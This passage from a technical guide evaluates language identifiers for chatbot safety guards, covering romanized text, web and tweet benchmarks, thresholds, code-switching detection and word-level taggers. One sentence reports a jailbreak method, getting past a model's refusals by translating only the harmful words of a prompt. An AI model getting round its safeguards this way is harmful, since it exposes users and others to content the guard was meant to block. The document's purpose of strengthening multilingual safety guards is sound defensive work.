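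Outside India, the results can be much worse. When Tichý and Libovický converted Russian, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Serbian and Macedonian text to Latin letters, fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID all scored an F1 of zero. The fourth identifier, GCLD3, reached 76% for Russian and 68% for Bulgarian but failed on Serbian and Macedonian. A score of zero suggests that an identifier has no label for the romanized form, since an identifier with such a label would sometimes be right. The first thing to check is therefore the list of labels, where "Hindi" may mean only Hindi in Devanagari.

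Other kinds of informal spelling lowered scores less. The identifiers mostly still scored above 80% on Czech, Slovak and Vietnamese texts without accents, and they scored above 70% on English with digits in place of some letters. Every identifier failed when there were spaces between all the letters of a word, but a clean-up step can remove those spaces before identification.

### Web pages and tweets

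*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test on web text. Volunteers labelled 373,230 lines from web pages in 109 languages that they knew, and the researchers ran eight identifiers on these lines and on several other collections. The table gives macro-F1 in percent for seven of the identifiers, leaving out AfroLID, which specialises in African languages. Each identifier's score counts only the languages it covers.

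| Identifier | Languages | Texts per second | Formal text | Social media | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 158 | 43,735 | 87.8 | 85.9 | 79.3 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 193 | 13,123 | 90.4 | 88.7 | 68.0 |
| fastText | 218 | 10,867 | 92.2 | 84.9 | 72.6 |
| FUN-LangID | 1,634 | 7,237 | 86.2 | 65.5 | 57.8 |
| GlotLID | 1,868 | 3,127 | 96.5 | 85.8 | 68.6 |
| CLD3 | 99 | 2,026 | 71.5 | 75.7 | 66.2 |
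| Franc | 414 | 520 | 80.4 | 66.4 | 61.3 |

GlotLID's score is 28 points lower on web text than on formal text, but the gap probably exaggerates the difficulty of web pages. The score is an average that gives every language equal weight, even those with almost no lines. Polish has only one line, so if an identifier wrongly labels one other line as Polish, the Polish F1 falls from 100% to 67%. Also, some lines are labeled "Arabic" and others "Modern Standard Arabic", and the automatic comparison may count one as a wrong answer for the other. When Meister and colleagues accepted either kind of label, UniLID was right on about 85% of the same collection. UniLID is a different identifier and was scored with a different measure, but its result suggests that web text isn't quite as hard as scores in the 60s imply.

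There is also a bias in the other direction, because Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing identifiers, including fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID, to find pages for the volunteers to label. Text that none of these identifiers recognised had little chance of getting into the test. The researchers also removed lines under ten characters, and the average line has 215, so the web scores are weak evidence of how well an identifier handles one-word messages.

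GlotLID labelled a list of football clubs, "Tags: Champions League, Liverpool F.C., Real Madrid C.F.", as Banjar, a language of Indonesia. It also mistook the English title of a piano quartet by Fauré for Afrikaans, and an English reference with a web address for Manx. Chat messages often contain product names, order numbers and links, which could cause similar mistakes.

*DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) also tested eight identifiers on different kinds of text. GlotLID scored 93.3% on formal text, 71.8% on tweets and 64.6% on SMOL, a collection of professional translations. The drop on SMOL comes mainly from languages that GlotLID doesn't support, although the paper describes both drops as losses on informal text. When only supported languages are counted, the SMOL score rises to 87.1%. The score on tweets stays at 71.8% because GlotLID already supports the languages in them.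 The drop on tweets seems to come from the way people write them, though some of the tweets also mix languages.

On those tweets, the best identifier was langid.py, a simple older program, with 77.4%. ConLID, a newer program designed for unfamiliar kinds of text, scored about 60%. This fits van der Goot's conclusion that larger models do better on text like their training data, while smaller ones do better on other text.

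The two studies differ on how hard it is to identify the language of social media posts. OpenLID-v2 scored 88.7% on the posts that Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used, while the OpenLID version that Ojo and colleagues tested scored 67.2% on theirs. The first set covers about 60 of OpenLID's languages and the second only six, so a few closely related languages could lower the second score a lot. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also converted the text to lower case and removed digits and symbols, which they found made identifiers more robust and which a defender can easily do too.

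### Coverage, speed and rare languages

The identifier's speed hardly matters for a chatbot. GlotLID takes about a third of a millisecond per text on a laptop-class chip, far less than a language model needs to produce an answer. UniLID took 0.3 milliseconds, about 1.9 times as long as fastText with 1,940 labels.

A large language model can also identify languages, but it costs much more to run. On 76 widely supported languages, GPT-5 scored 91.8% and GlotLID 93.5%. On 1,351 languages, the gap widened to about 20 points. Models newer than GPT-5, which is from 2025, may have caught up, but a small identifier is the more sensible default.

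Choosing how many languages the identifier should cover is harder, but a broad identifier whose labels are grouped into "the guard covers this" and "the guard does not" is usually better. A narrow identifier has to label every message in an unsupported language as a supported one. That is a serious disadvantage for safety work, because messages in languages the guard doesn't cover are the ones the system most needs to notice. A narrow identifier does avoid some errors, such as mistaking a list of football clubs for Banjar, but on clean text extra labels lower the score only slightly. Meister and colleagues compared two UniLID models, and the one with 1,940 labels scored 0.2 to 0.9 points lower than the one limited to the roughly 80 languages in the test.

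However, when an identifier labels a message as a rare language, the label is often wrong, even if the identifier seldom makes mistakes overall. Suppose a service gets 100,000 messages a day, 50 of them in Welsh. The identifier finds 48 of these but also labels 0.1% of all other messages as Welsh, which is about 100. Two-thirds of the "Welsh" messages are then in some other language. Fedorova and colleagues cite earlier work in which an identifier had a median F1 of 98% on benchmark data, but the collections it produced from real web pages had a median of 5% correctly labeled text.

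UniLID is most useful for languages or romanized forms that other identifiers don't cover. A developer can add a language with few examples and without retraining the rest. With 25 training paragraphs per language, UniLID was right 89% of the time and fastText 13%. Chat messages are shorter than these paragraphs, so a developer would need more than 25 of them. UniLID is a weaker choice for non-Latin scripts. It scored 81% on a group of languages written in Devanagari, while fastText scored 93%, and the gap was over 20 points for Greek and Hebrew scripts. Meister and colleagues attribute this to a vocabulary that comes mostly from text in Latin letters.

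### Getting an identifier to answer "unknown"

The four identifiers that Tichý and Libovický tested always return exactly one language. The usual way to get an "unknown" is to set a threshold. In the earlier example, a threshold of 50% would reject "pan" (33%) and accept "pan con queso" (97%).

A threshold works less well for languages the identifier wasn't trained on. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 6, 2 and 2 give the same probabilities as −4, −8 and −8, even if the negative scores mean that the text resembles none of the languages. An identifier that wasn't trained on Galician could therefore give a Galician message a 97% probability of being Spanish.

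Training a separate "unknown" class is also difficult because, as *Open-Set Language Identification* (2017) points out, developers can collect plenty of text in the languages they want but can hardly collect samples of every other language. OpenLID-v3 has a class for text that isn't language at all, such as computer code and garbled characters, and uses a threshold of 50% for languages outside its 194. Its developers had noticed that some language labels are often assigned to text that fits no other label. They call these "trash bin" languages, and Ligurian, from northern Italy, was one of them in a large web collection. If many messages to a shop in Mumbai are labeled Ligurian, they are probably product codes.

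Another option is to accept a label only if two identifiers agree on it. This gave Fedorova and colleagues the lowest false positive rate on all three of their general benchmarks. But OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID did not agree on the correct label for any of the Twitter users.

A threshold is easier to choose if the identifier is well calibrated, meaning that the answers it gives a probability of 90% are right 90% of the time. These studies mainly report F1 and false positive rates, which don't measure calibration. The name "calibrated UniLID" is misleading because it refers to two corrections that raise accuracy. Meister and colleagues state that they did not measure whether the probabilities match how often the answers are right, so anyone deploying the identifier has to check this themselves.

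### Testing on the deployment's own messages

Lingua, another identifier, comes with a useful model for such a test. The documentation for Lingua describes separate test sets of single words, word pairs and full sentences for each language. The same idea works with real messages:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages, with suitable privacy protection, and sort them by length, for example under 20 characters, 20 to 50, 50 to 100 and longer. Add extra messages in the less common languages, which a random sample may miss, but keep them separate so that they don't distort the overall rates.

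2. Have speakers of the languages label the messages without seeing the identifier's answers. Let them give several labels to a message like "pan", and "no language" to an order number. Set mixed-language messages aside for a different test.

3. Keep romanized messages as users typed them, and report them separately from those in the original script.

4. Run each candidate identifier with the clean-up steps that the deployed system will use. Record the first and second choice and their probabilities.

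5. Calculate recall and the false positive rate for each group of languages that the system treats alike, at each length. An answer counts as correct if it matches any of the labels that the speakers gave.

6. Choose a threshold on half of the messages and measure the result on the other half. UniLID's corrected version scored 95.6% on a collection that included text its developers had used to choose settings, and 94.9% on the part they had not used.

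Suppose an identifier correctly labels 210 of 300 messages under 20 characters, or 70%. If it labels only the messages where its probability is at least 80%, it labels 150 and gets 141 right, or 94%. The other 150 have no label, so the system needs a safe default for them. Counting correct labels also shows whether the probabilities are reliable. If the identifier gives 100 of these messages a probability of about 95% but only 80 of the labels are correct, it is overconfident on short text and needs a higher threshold there.

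About 200 messages per language and length are enough to measure a recall of 90% to within four points. Measuring false positives takes more messages. If an identifier makes no false positives for a language in 300 messages, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would be 1,000 wrong labels a day on traffic of 100,000 messages. Running the identifier on a day's unlabelled messages and reading a few dozen from each unexpected language quickly shows which languages it assigns to names and codes.

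## Checking whether an identifier notices the second language

An identifier that labels all-Spanish and all-English text almost perfectly can still miss a switch between the two languages. In published tests, ready-made identifiers rarely named both languages of a mixed sentence. Settings that make them find more switches also make them report a second language in text that has only one, so a test has to count both missed switches and false reports.

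### Why one language crowds out the other

Most identifiers use softmax, which makes the probabilities of all languages add up to 1, so English can score higher only if another language scores lower. Suppose an identifier is given "Mi hermano está leyendo un libro about birds" and assigns a probability of 0.72 to Spanish, 0.21 to English and 0.07 to Portuguese. To detect more than one language, a developer can accept every language above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.3, the identifier returns only Spanish, although English was a clear second.

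English can reach a probability of 0.3 only if Spanish has at most 0.7, which is 2.33 times as much. That ratio corresponds to a gap of 0.85 between their scores, but the gap here is 1.23, so English stays below 0.3. Training tends to widen such gaps because each training text has one correct language, and the identifier learns to bring that language's probability as close to 1 as possible.

Lowering the cut-off to 0.2 would catch the English in this sentence. But the same identifier might give a sentence entirely in Spanish 0.75 for Spanish and 0.22 for Portuguese, and it would then report a switch that isn't there.

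The alternative is to score each language independently with a sigmoid function:

σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*))

This turns a language's score *s* into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other languages' scores, so two languages can both have values close to 1. The scores below are invented to match the example.

| Language | Score | Softmax | Sigmoid | Sigmoid if every score is 1 higher |
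|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2.00 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| English | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Portuguese | −0.33 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the sigmoid correctly returns Spanish and English. However, if a name or an odd spelling raises every score by 1, Portuguese passes the cut-off too, while the softmax probabilities stay the same. Because softmax makes languages compete for probability, it hides real second languages but also suppresses spurious ones.

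Mitsumori, Wiesner and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Spoken Language Identification as Multi-Label Set Prediction*, compared the two methods on speech, where this last step works the same way. To find the second language, the softmax model needed a cut-off below 0.0001, and one of about 0.00000001 for mixed sentences that people had read aloud. At such low cut-offs, it also gave extra labels to recordings in one language. The sigmoid model's useful cut-offs were much closer together, but even with the best one, its accuracy on single-language speech was about ten points lower than when it just took the top language. Both models had been trained on mixed speech, so such training doesn't by itself make a cut-off reliable.

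### Three identifiers on six test sets

The most thorough comparison on text comes from Burchell, Birch and colleagues (2024), in *Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think*. They tested three identifiers:

- *OpenLID* uses softmax. They accepted every language with a probability above 0.3, which allows at most three labels and sometimes gives none.
- *MultiLID*, which they built themselves, learned from the same texts but uses a sigmoid. It always returns the top language and adds a second one if its score is more than two standard deviations above the average for all languages.
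- *Franc* compares three-letter sequences. They accepted its second choice if it scored above 0.99, where the first choice always scores 1.

MultiLID's rule sets a low threshold for detecting a second language. If the top language scores 0.9 and nearly all of the others score zero, the second needs a score of only about 0.13.

The test sets contain between 376 and 9,869 sentences each, some mixed and some in one language. An answer is an exact match only if it names all the right languages and no others. The results, in percent, were:

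| Test set | Share mixed | All: MultiLID | All: OpenLID | All: Franc | Mixed only: MultiLID | Mixed only: OpenLID | Mixed only: Franc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish-English | 98.9 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Indonesian-English | 93.5 | 18.4 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 15.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Basque-Spanish | 59.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 20.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Spanish-English | 35.2 | 37.9 | 41.7 | 14.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
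| Chinese-English | 27.8 | 50.8 | 50.7 | 30.1 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Standard and Egyptian Arabic | 14.5 | 34.5 | 62.5 | 69.1 | 9.9 | 3.7 | 0.0 |

On mixed sentences alone, no identifier reached an exact match of 16% on any of the six language pairs. MultiLID did best on all six. For comparison, OpenLID had an exact match of 92.6% on single-language sentences in 201 languages.

The columns for all sentences are misleading because they mostly reflect results on the plain ones. Franc has the highest figure in the table, 69.1% on the Arabic set, but it got no mixed sentences right. It doesn't cover Egyptian Arabic, so it labelled nearly every sentence Standard Arabic, which was correct for most of the set.

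### How a missed switch can look like a good score

Precision and recall can hide the problem too. On the Turkish-English set, OpenLID's precision was close to 100% for both languages and its recall for Turkish was 95.2%. Its recall for English was 3.2%. Nearly every sentence in the set contains Turkish, so "Turkish" is almost always a correct label, and an average of the two recalls would come to a respectable-looking 49%. In fact OpenLID labelled 341 of the 376 sentences as Turkish alone and only 5 as Turkish and English. MultiLID did so for 214 and 23. (The paper's table of these counts seems to have the two names the wrong way round, since only this reading fits its other results.)

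Burchell and colleagues therefore preferred exact match, along with two other measures. *Hamming loss* treats each of the 201 languages as a yes-or-no question and gives the share of wrong answers:

Hamming loss = (number of missing labels + number of false labels) / (201 × number of sentences)

The other measure is the false positive rate, averaged over all languages. On the mixed sentences, the results were:

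| Test set | Hamming loss: MultiLID | Hamming loss: OpenLID | Hamming loss: Franc | False positives: MultiLID | False positives: OpenLID | False positives: Franc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish-English | 0.00737 | 0.00535 | 0.00907 | 0.00206 | 0.00028 | 0.00117 |
| Indonesian-English | 0.00634 | 0.00704 | 0.01030 | 0.00175 | 0.00097 | 0.00148 |
| Basque-Spanish | 0.00789 | 0.00563 | 0.00979 | 0.00226 | 0.00041 | 0.00171 |
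| Spanish-English | 0.00844 | 0.00729 | 0.01050 | 0.00259 | 0.00099 | 0.00190 |
| Chinese-English | 0.00618 | 0.00637 | 0.00777 | 0.00107 | 0.00070 | 0.00062 |
| Standard and Egyptian Arabic | 0.00766 | 0.00584 | 0.00535 | 0.00294 | 0.00059 | 0.00013 |

The Hamming losses in the table are small only because there are so many languages. If a sentence mixes Turkish and English and the identifier returns only Turkish, it is right about 200 of the 201 languages. Its Hamming loss is 1/201, or about 0.005, even though it missed the switch. A program that labelled every sentence in the Turkish-English set "Turkish" would also get about 0.005 on the mixed sentences, which is better than every Hamming loss in the table.

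Multiplying the figures by 201 makes them easier to read. On mixed Turkish-English sentences, OpenLID made about 1.1 mistakes per sentence and MultiLID about 1.5. MultiLID added about 41 false labels per 100 sentences, compared with about 6 for OpenLID. The sigmoid helped MultiLID find more of the switches but also led to more false labels. MultiLID gave the Turkish-English set labels from 54 different languages, compared with 11 for OpenLID.

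OpenLID's false positive rate is low partly because it sometimes returns no label. It returned none for 12.0% of the mixed Spanish-English sentences and 9.2% of the Indonesian-English ones. Someone collecting text would lose those sentences, but a safety system could treat a missing label as a warning that the text is unusual. The warning would be weak, since only 0.8% of the mixed Turkish-English sentences got no label.

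False second labels matter most in ordinary traffic, where few messages are mixed. MultiLID returned an average of 1.11 labels for plain sentences. It always returns one or two, so about 11% of plain sentences got a false second language. Suppose a service gets 10,000 messages, 300 of them mixed. Even if MultiLID gave two labels to all 300, it would also give two to about 1,070 plain messages, so only 22% of the apparent switches would be real.

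### Asking for two languages

A developer can also drop the cut-off and always take the two most probable languages. Ojo and colleagues did this with sentences in ten language pairs and still found very few full matches. The best result was 16.0%, for OpenLID on Basque mixed with Spanish. GlotLID reached 11.9% on the same pair and 10.1% on English mixed with Indonesian, and most of the other results were close to zero. Some of the zeros are probably due more to missing labels than to a failure to notice the switch. OpenLID, for example, was trained without romanized Indian languages, so it can hardly recognise Hindi in Latin letters.

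Ojo and colleagues also report "partial match" scores of around 50% and conclude that the identifiers often detect one of the two languages. Partial match divides the number of correct labels by the number of different languages in the identifier's answer and the true labels combined, so naming only Turkish for a Turkish-English sentence scores 1/2. Franc scored exactly 50.0% on eight of the ten pairs. That would mean it found one language in every sentence, which is implausible for a program with an F1 of 30.5% on tweets. The averages probably cover only the sentences where the identifier got one language right, in which case they don't show how often that happened.

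Taking two languages does find more switches than a high cut-off. On mixed sentences from the same Basque-Spanish collection, OpenLID had an exact match of 16.0% this way and 1.9% with the cut-off of 0.3. But it also guarantees a wrong answer for every plain message. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, measured both effects on eight language pairs. They tested GlotLID and LiteLID, their own identifier, which had also trained on single words. The exact match, in percent, was:

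| Languages returned | GlotLID: mixed | GlotLID: plain | LiteLID: mixed | LiteLID: plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most probable one | 0 | 97 | 0 | 99 |
| The two most probable | 20 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| All above 0.1 | 6 | 95 | 15 | 94 |

With a cut-off of 0.1, GlotLID did almost as well on text in one language as it did when limited to one label, but it correctly labelled only one mixed sentence in seventeen. Even when it had to name two languages, it got both right in only a fifth of the mixed sentences. The cut-off is only part of the problem, because the second language often isn't GlotLID's second-ranked guess.

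One reason is that the second language often takes up little of the text. In the six language pairs with word-by-word labels, it averaged between 11 and 24 characters per sentence, about the length of "falling in love". Identifiers often mislabel text that short even when it stands alone.

Methods that consider each word separately do better. Radoła and colleagues reached 54% on mixed text and 88% on single-language text by first assigning words to languages. *MixLID* (Hong, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.2% average accuracy on individual tokens in one mixed-language benchmark.

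### When people disagree about the label

People can easily recognize some mixed sentences, such as Burchell and colleagues' example of a tweet that starts "delete that tweet" and continues "ya lo hize" ("I already did"). The same paper gives a harder example, "hoy me siento bien senior" ("today I feel good senior"). The last word could be English or perhaps a misspelling of the Spanish *señor*. If it is English, it could be a switch or a word that the writer's friends all use in Spanish. Single words like this are the most common ambiguous cases.

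Identifiers also fail on text that isn't ambiguous. "Deri ceket sezonu acilsinnnnnn cool kids of bursaaaaa" is a Turkish announcement of leather jacket season followed by an English greeting to the cool kids of Bursa, a Turkish city. OpenLID labelled it Latvian. MultiLID gave it two labels, Latgalian, which is spoken in Latvia, and Wolof, which is spoken in West Africa. Burchell and colleagues suspect that the stretched spelling caused the errors, because repeated letters produce character sequences that are rare in normal text. Shortening long runs of a letter before identification might help, though they did not try it.

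They found no such excuse for other mistakes. In one sentence, the English words "falling in love at a coffee shop" follow a long stretch of ordinary Turkish. MultiLID detected both languages, but OpenLID detected only Turkish.

The number of sentences that count as mixed depends heavily on the rule for borrowed words. In *Borrowing or Codeswitching?*, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2022) relabelled 9,500 mostly Spanish tweets. The original annotators were told to ask whether a grandparent who spoke only one language would recognise a word as part of that language. They applied the rule inconsistently, labelling words such as "server" and "tweet" sometimes as Spanish and sometimes as English.

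The new rules treat an English word as borrowed if it is in a standard Spanish dictionary, has its own article in the Spanish Wikipedia or follows Spanish word order, as in "mensajes offline". Under these rules, 2,495 tweets contain a switch, 2,017 contain a borrowing and 403 contain both. If every borrowing counted as a switch, the number of mixed tweets would rise 65%, from 2,495 to 4,109. An identifier that treated "online" in a Spanish sentence as Spanish would then have hundreds more recorded misses for the same output.

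The same problem is harder with Kazakh and Russian, because both use Cyrillic and everyday Kazakh contains many Russian words. *Loanword or Switch?* (Savelyev, 2026) counts "Качествосы жақсы, арзан" ("The quality is good, it's cheap") as Kazakh, because the Russian word for "quality" has a Kazakh ending. It counts "Курьер молодец, уақытында әкелді" ("Well done to the courier, it came on time") as mixed, because a Russian clause comes before a Kazakh one. A crude filter that looked for letters specific to each language flagged 27,628 Telegram messages as mixed. Savelyev checked them by hand and found that only 460, or 1.7%, were.

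Savelyev scored every system on the same 461 messages with the same labels. One version of Lingua found 98.8% of the mixed messages, but only 76.8% of the messages it called mixed really were. For a language model fine-tuned on his labels, both figures were 95.0%. These results don't quite support his conclusion that the labelling rule, more than the choice of model, is the main difficulty, because testing that would require scoring the same systems under two different rules. He was also the only annotator, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed with him.

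Large language models also have trouble telling loanwords from language switches. According to *Are Language Models Borrowing-Blind?* (2025), they often mistook switches, such as the English word "really", for loanwords in sentences in Northern Kurdish and other languages. Some of OpenAI's models instead mistook loanwords for switches.

The best rule for deciding whether a message counts as mixed may be different for safety work than for linguistics. If a guard handles Spanish well, the English word "online" in a Spanish sentence is unlikely to cause trouble, and flagging it only adds false alarms. But a system can't ignore all single-word switches, since Ifebi and colleagues often got past a model's refusals by translating only the words that made a prompt harmful. A sensible compromise is to have annotators sort messages into "mixed", "plain" and "unclear", and to report the unclear ones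 separately.

### From tweets to prompts

None of these tests used real prompts. Four of Burchell and colleagues' six test sets come wholly or partly from Twitter, where people write for an audience and stretch their spelling for effect. The Basque-Spanish set is the closest to prompts, because volunteers wrote its mixed sentences as alternatives to chatbot training texts. MultiLID's exact match on those sentences was 2.5% and OpenLID's was 1.9%, so the weakness isn't limited to tweets.

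Real prompts may be as short as tweets, or shorter. Bush and colleagues report that the messages students in Curaçao and Aruba sent to chatbots averaged 6 to 11 words. Two-thirds of the students said they mainly use English with AI, although most use Papiamentu with family and friends. Their tweets would probably have a different mixture of languages than their prompts.

Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, examined 335 mixed Korean-English conversations between users and chatbots. Some users mixed languages within a sentence, as on Twitter. Others followed a pattern specific to prompts, pasting in a text in one language and adding an instruction in the other, such as an English passage followed by a question in Korean about whether an AI wrote it. If the passage has 1,000 characters and the instruction 40, the instruction makes up less than 4% of the message, and an identifier that averages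 over the whole text will probably miss it, even though the instruction determines what the model does. Checking for two scripts is enough to find a switch between Korean and English. Spanish and English share a script, so identifying the language of each paragraph separately should help there.

A test on about 200 mixed prompts and 1,000 plain ones is enough for a first estimate of how many switches an identifier misses and how many it reports where there are none. If 2.7% of messages are mixed, as in the study by Bush and colleagues, finding 200 means reading about 7,400. A language model can label the messages first. Bush and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini label every message and then corrected the labels by hand. The identifier under test should not be used to select the messages, because the sample would then leave out the switches it misses.

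## Locating the switch word by word

A system has to label parts of a message separately to find where the language changes. The methods range from counting letters by script, which takes a few lines of code, to transformers and optimization programs that choose among more than a hundred languages. The best label over 90% of words correctly in mixed text from well-studied language pairs. They do worse on romanized text and on single inserted words, and their developers did not test them on text written to evade detection.

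### Counting letters by script

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, also assigns each letter to a script, such as Latin, Devanagari or Han (Chinese characters). A program can therefore count the letters in each script. "My brother 在看书" ("My brother is reading a book") has nine Latin letters and three Han characters, so it almost certainly mixes languages. This method needs no training and can detect a single character from another script. But the proportions are a poor measure of how much of each language a sentence contains, because the three Han characters here are a quarter of the total but three of the five words.

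Telling the scripts apart is enough to find a switch between Chinese and English. In *MaskLID*, Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024) left such text out of their tests because software can separate the two scripts perfectly and then identify the language of each part.

Counting scripts misses the switch in "Mi hermano is reading a book" and "My brother kitab padh raha hai", because both sentences use only Latin letters. It can also raise false alarms, since Japanese normally combines several scripts and a Chinese message may contain a brand name or a web address in Latin letters. Results from a 2014 contest suggest that such items cause difficulty. Solorio, Blair and colleagues (2014), in *Overview for the First Shared Task on Language Identification in Code-Switched Data*, expected Chinese-English tweets to be the easiest, but the best system's F1 was only 76% on English words, 66% on names,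 and 34% on usernames, symbols and similar items. The system probably confused some of the names and other items with English words.

A system that takes little compute can tell languages apart by script where their scripts differ and use an ordinary language identifier elsewhere. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) separated Amharic and Burmese from English by script and ran Lingua on each word for most other languages. For Igbo, it used fastText with an English dictionary to catch the English words that fastText missed. On average, these methods labeled 93.3% of words correctly.

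### Taggers for a known language pair

A tagger labels each word using its spelling and its neighbours. In the Spanish tweet "ni el header he hecho" ("I haven't even done the header"), spelling alone can't identify the language of "he", which is a pronoun in English and a verb form in Spanish. The next word, *hecho*, is Spanish and belongs to the same verb, so Spanish is the better label. But the previous word, *header*, is English, and systems in the 2014 contest often got "he" wrong. Most also had difficulty with tweets that contained only one word of the other language.

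Many of the contest systems used a conditional random field. This model scores each possible label for a word using features such as the word's ending, its capital letters and the one to three words on either side. It also scores each pair of neighbouring labels, then picks the sequence of labels with the highest total. A word that fits both languages therefore tends to get the same label as the words around it.

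A second contest followed in 2016, which Molina, Rey-Villamizar and colleagues (2019), in *Overview for the Second Shared Task on Language Identification in Code-Switched Data*, describe. The best F1 scores in the two contests, in percent, were:

| Year | Language pair | Labelling words | Finding mixed tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Nepali-English | 95.9 | 97.7 |
| 2014 | Spanish-English | 94.0 | 82.2 |
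| 2014 | Chinese-English | 89.2 | 89.4 |
| 2014 | Standard and Egyptian Arabic | 79.9 | 41.7 |
| 2016 | Spanish-English | 97.3 | 90 |
| 2016 | Standard and Egyptian Arabic | 87.6 | 50 |

A tweet counted as mixed if the system found at least one word from each language, so a single mistake could change the result. The 2016 Spanish-English tweets averaged about 11 words and symbols. If 97.3% of labels are right and mistakes are independent, about a quarter of tweets that long have at least one wrong label. The word scores also overstate how well the system works, because many labels are easy. A simple list of words from the training data scored 82.8% on the same tweets.

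For Arabic in 2016, the official tweet-level score was 83%, compared with 50% in the table. The official score also counts tweets written in only one variety of Arabic, which made up 83% of the test, so the lower figure is more relevant for detecting switches.

These taggers had a large advantage over a detector in a chatbot, because the organizers named the two languages in advance and supplied labelled tweets in both. *LinCE* (2020), a later benchmark that combines ten collections, also uses a fixed set of four language pairs. A tagger for Spanish and English can't label a word as Portuguese. The 2016 contest included a label for words from a third language, but only 19 of the 121,446 items in the Spanish-English test had it, and nearly every system scored zero on them.

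Performance also fell on other kinds of text. The system that was best at finding mixed Nepali-English tweets scored 97.7% on tweets but only 59.6% on Facebook posts and comments. Most of the training tweets were mixed, but most of the Facebook texts were in a single language, as is more typical of the messages a chatbot receives. A company that trains its own tagger should therefore include plenty of single-language messages in the training data.

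Human labels also limit accuracy. Çetinoğlu and colleagues cite a collection of Bengali, Hindi and English text in which annotators gave almost 7% of the distinct words more than one language label. Words that combine two languages are even harder to label. In Çetinoğlu and colleagues' collection of Turkish-German tweets, 93.4% of such words occurred only once, so a tagger can't learn them from a list.

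### Taggers for many languages

A tagger that chooses among a hundred languages for every word tends to find too many of them. Zhang, Riesa and colleagues (2018), in *A Fast, Compact, Accurate Model for Language Identification of Codemixed Text*, limited this by allowing only certain combinations. Their model, CMX, works in two stages:

1. A small neural network gives each word a probability for each of 100 languages. It uses sequences of one to four characters, the script, and a table with the languages in which 6.2 million words occur. It also uses the spelling and table entries of the words on either side.

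2. The program takes each single language and each of 100 permitted pairs in turn. For each, it gives every word its more probable language from that pair, adds up the scores, and keeps the combination with the highest total.

Suppose the network scores Indonesian slightly above Hindi for "kitab" in "My brother kitab padh raha hai". Labelling each word separately would give three languages. The program instead chooses the pair English and Hindi, because using Hindi lowers the score only slightly on "kitab", while using Indonesian would lower it a lot on the other three Hindi words.

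When CMX labelled each word separately, it found an average of 1.78 languages per sentence, compared with a true average of 1.15. Restricting the labels to permitted language pairs lowered this to 1.27 and raised accuracy on mixed text from 87.8% to 93.6%. Penalizing each switch helped much less. However, nearly all the permitted pairs include English, and the method can't correctly label a message that mixes an unlisted pair or contains three languages.

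CMX correctly identified the language of 93.4% of words on average across three collections of mixed text, compared with 73.9% for the better of two earlier systems. Its accuracy was 98.4% when English was mixed with Hindi in Devanagari, but only 87.4% when the test also included romanized Hindi. It processes about 206,000 characters per second, or a typical message in under a millisecond. A version without the word table needs only 0.9 megabytes of memory and averaged 90.9%. Radoła and colleagues believe that Google, which developed CMX, never released it.

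Newer taggers use transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, which can take the whole message into account. MixLID, released in October 2026 by Hong and colleagues, has labels for 111 combinations of language and script and doesn't need to be given the language pair. Its first training stage used 123 million single-language examples, in which every word got the label of its sentence. The second used about 634,000 more examples, made by joining labelled mixed sentences and by swapping English words with loanwords from other languages. This second stage raised accuracy on mixed text from 53.8% to 93.2% of words, with results ranging from 83.3% for Danish-English to 98.0% for German-English.

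The 93.2% may be a little too high, because software labelled the test sentences, and they came from the same source as the training material. MixLID reached 94.5% on a separate benchmark, but that test covered only English mixed with German, Spanish or Chinese. MixLID is probably the best starting point for a defender whose users write in languages it supports. But it supports Hindi only in Devanagari script, so it can't correctly label Hindi written in Latin letters, such as "kitab padh raha hai".

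A tagger trained on romanized text avoids that problem but may still do badly. *EnTaCs* (2026) trained one for Tamil and English in Latin letters and reports 93.3% accuracy, with an F1 of 93.2% on English words but only 63.8% on Tamil ones. Accuracy that high is possible with a Tamil F1 that low only if Tamil made up at most about an eighth of the test words. In the messages *EnTaCs* then analysed, the tagger labelled 62.8% of the words as Tamil, so the 93.3% is a poor guide to how well it worked on them.

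### Masking the dominant language

MaskLID needs no training on mixed text. It uses an existing fastText identifier, such as GlotLID or OpenLID, and runs it again after removing the words that support the first answer. In the form that Kargaran and colleagues tested, it has four steps:

1. Identify the language of the whole text.
2. Rank the languages for each word by the identifier's scores. If the language from step 1 is among the top three, mask the word.
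3. Check the first answer. Collect the words for which that language is among the top 15, and see whether the identifier gives it a probability of at least 90% on those words alone. If not, collect more words and check again.
4. If more than 20 bytes of text remain, repeat the process once with what is left. Otherwise stop.

The rule about the top three languages protects against confusion between related languages. A Turkish word on its own may score highest for Azerbaijani. If MaskLID masked only the words that score highest for Turkish, the remaining Turkish words could make Azerbaijani look like the second language.

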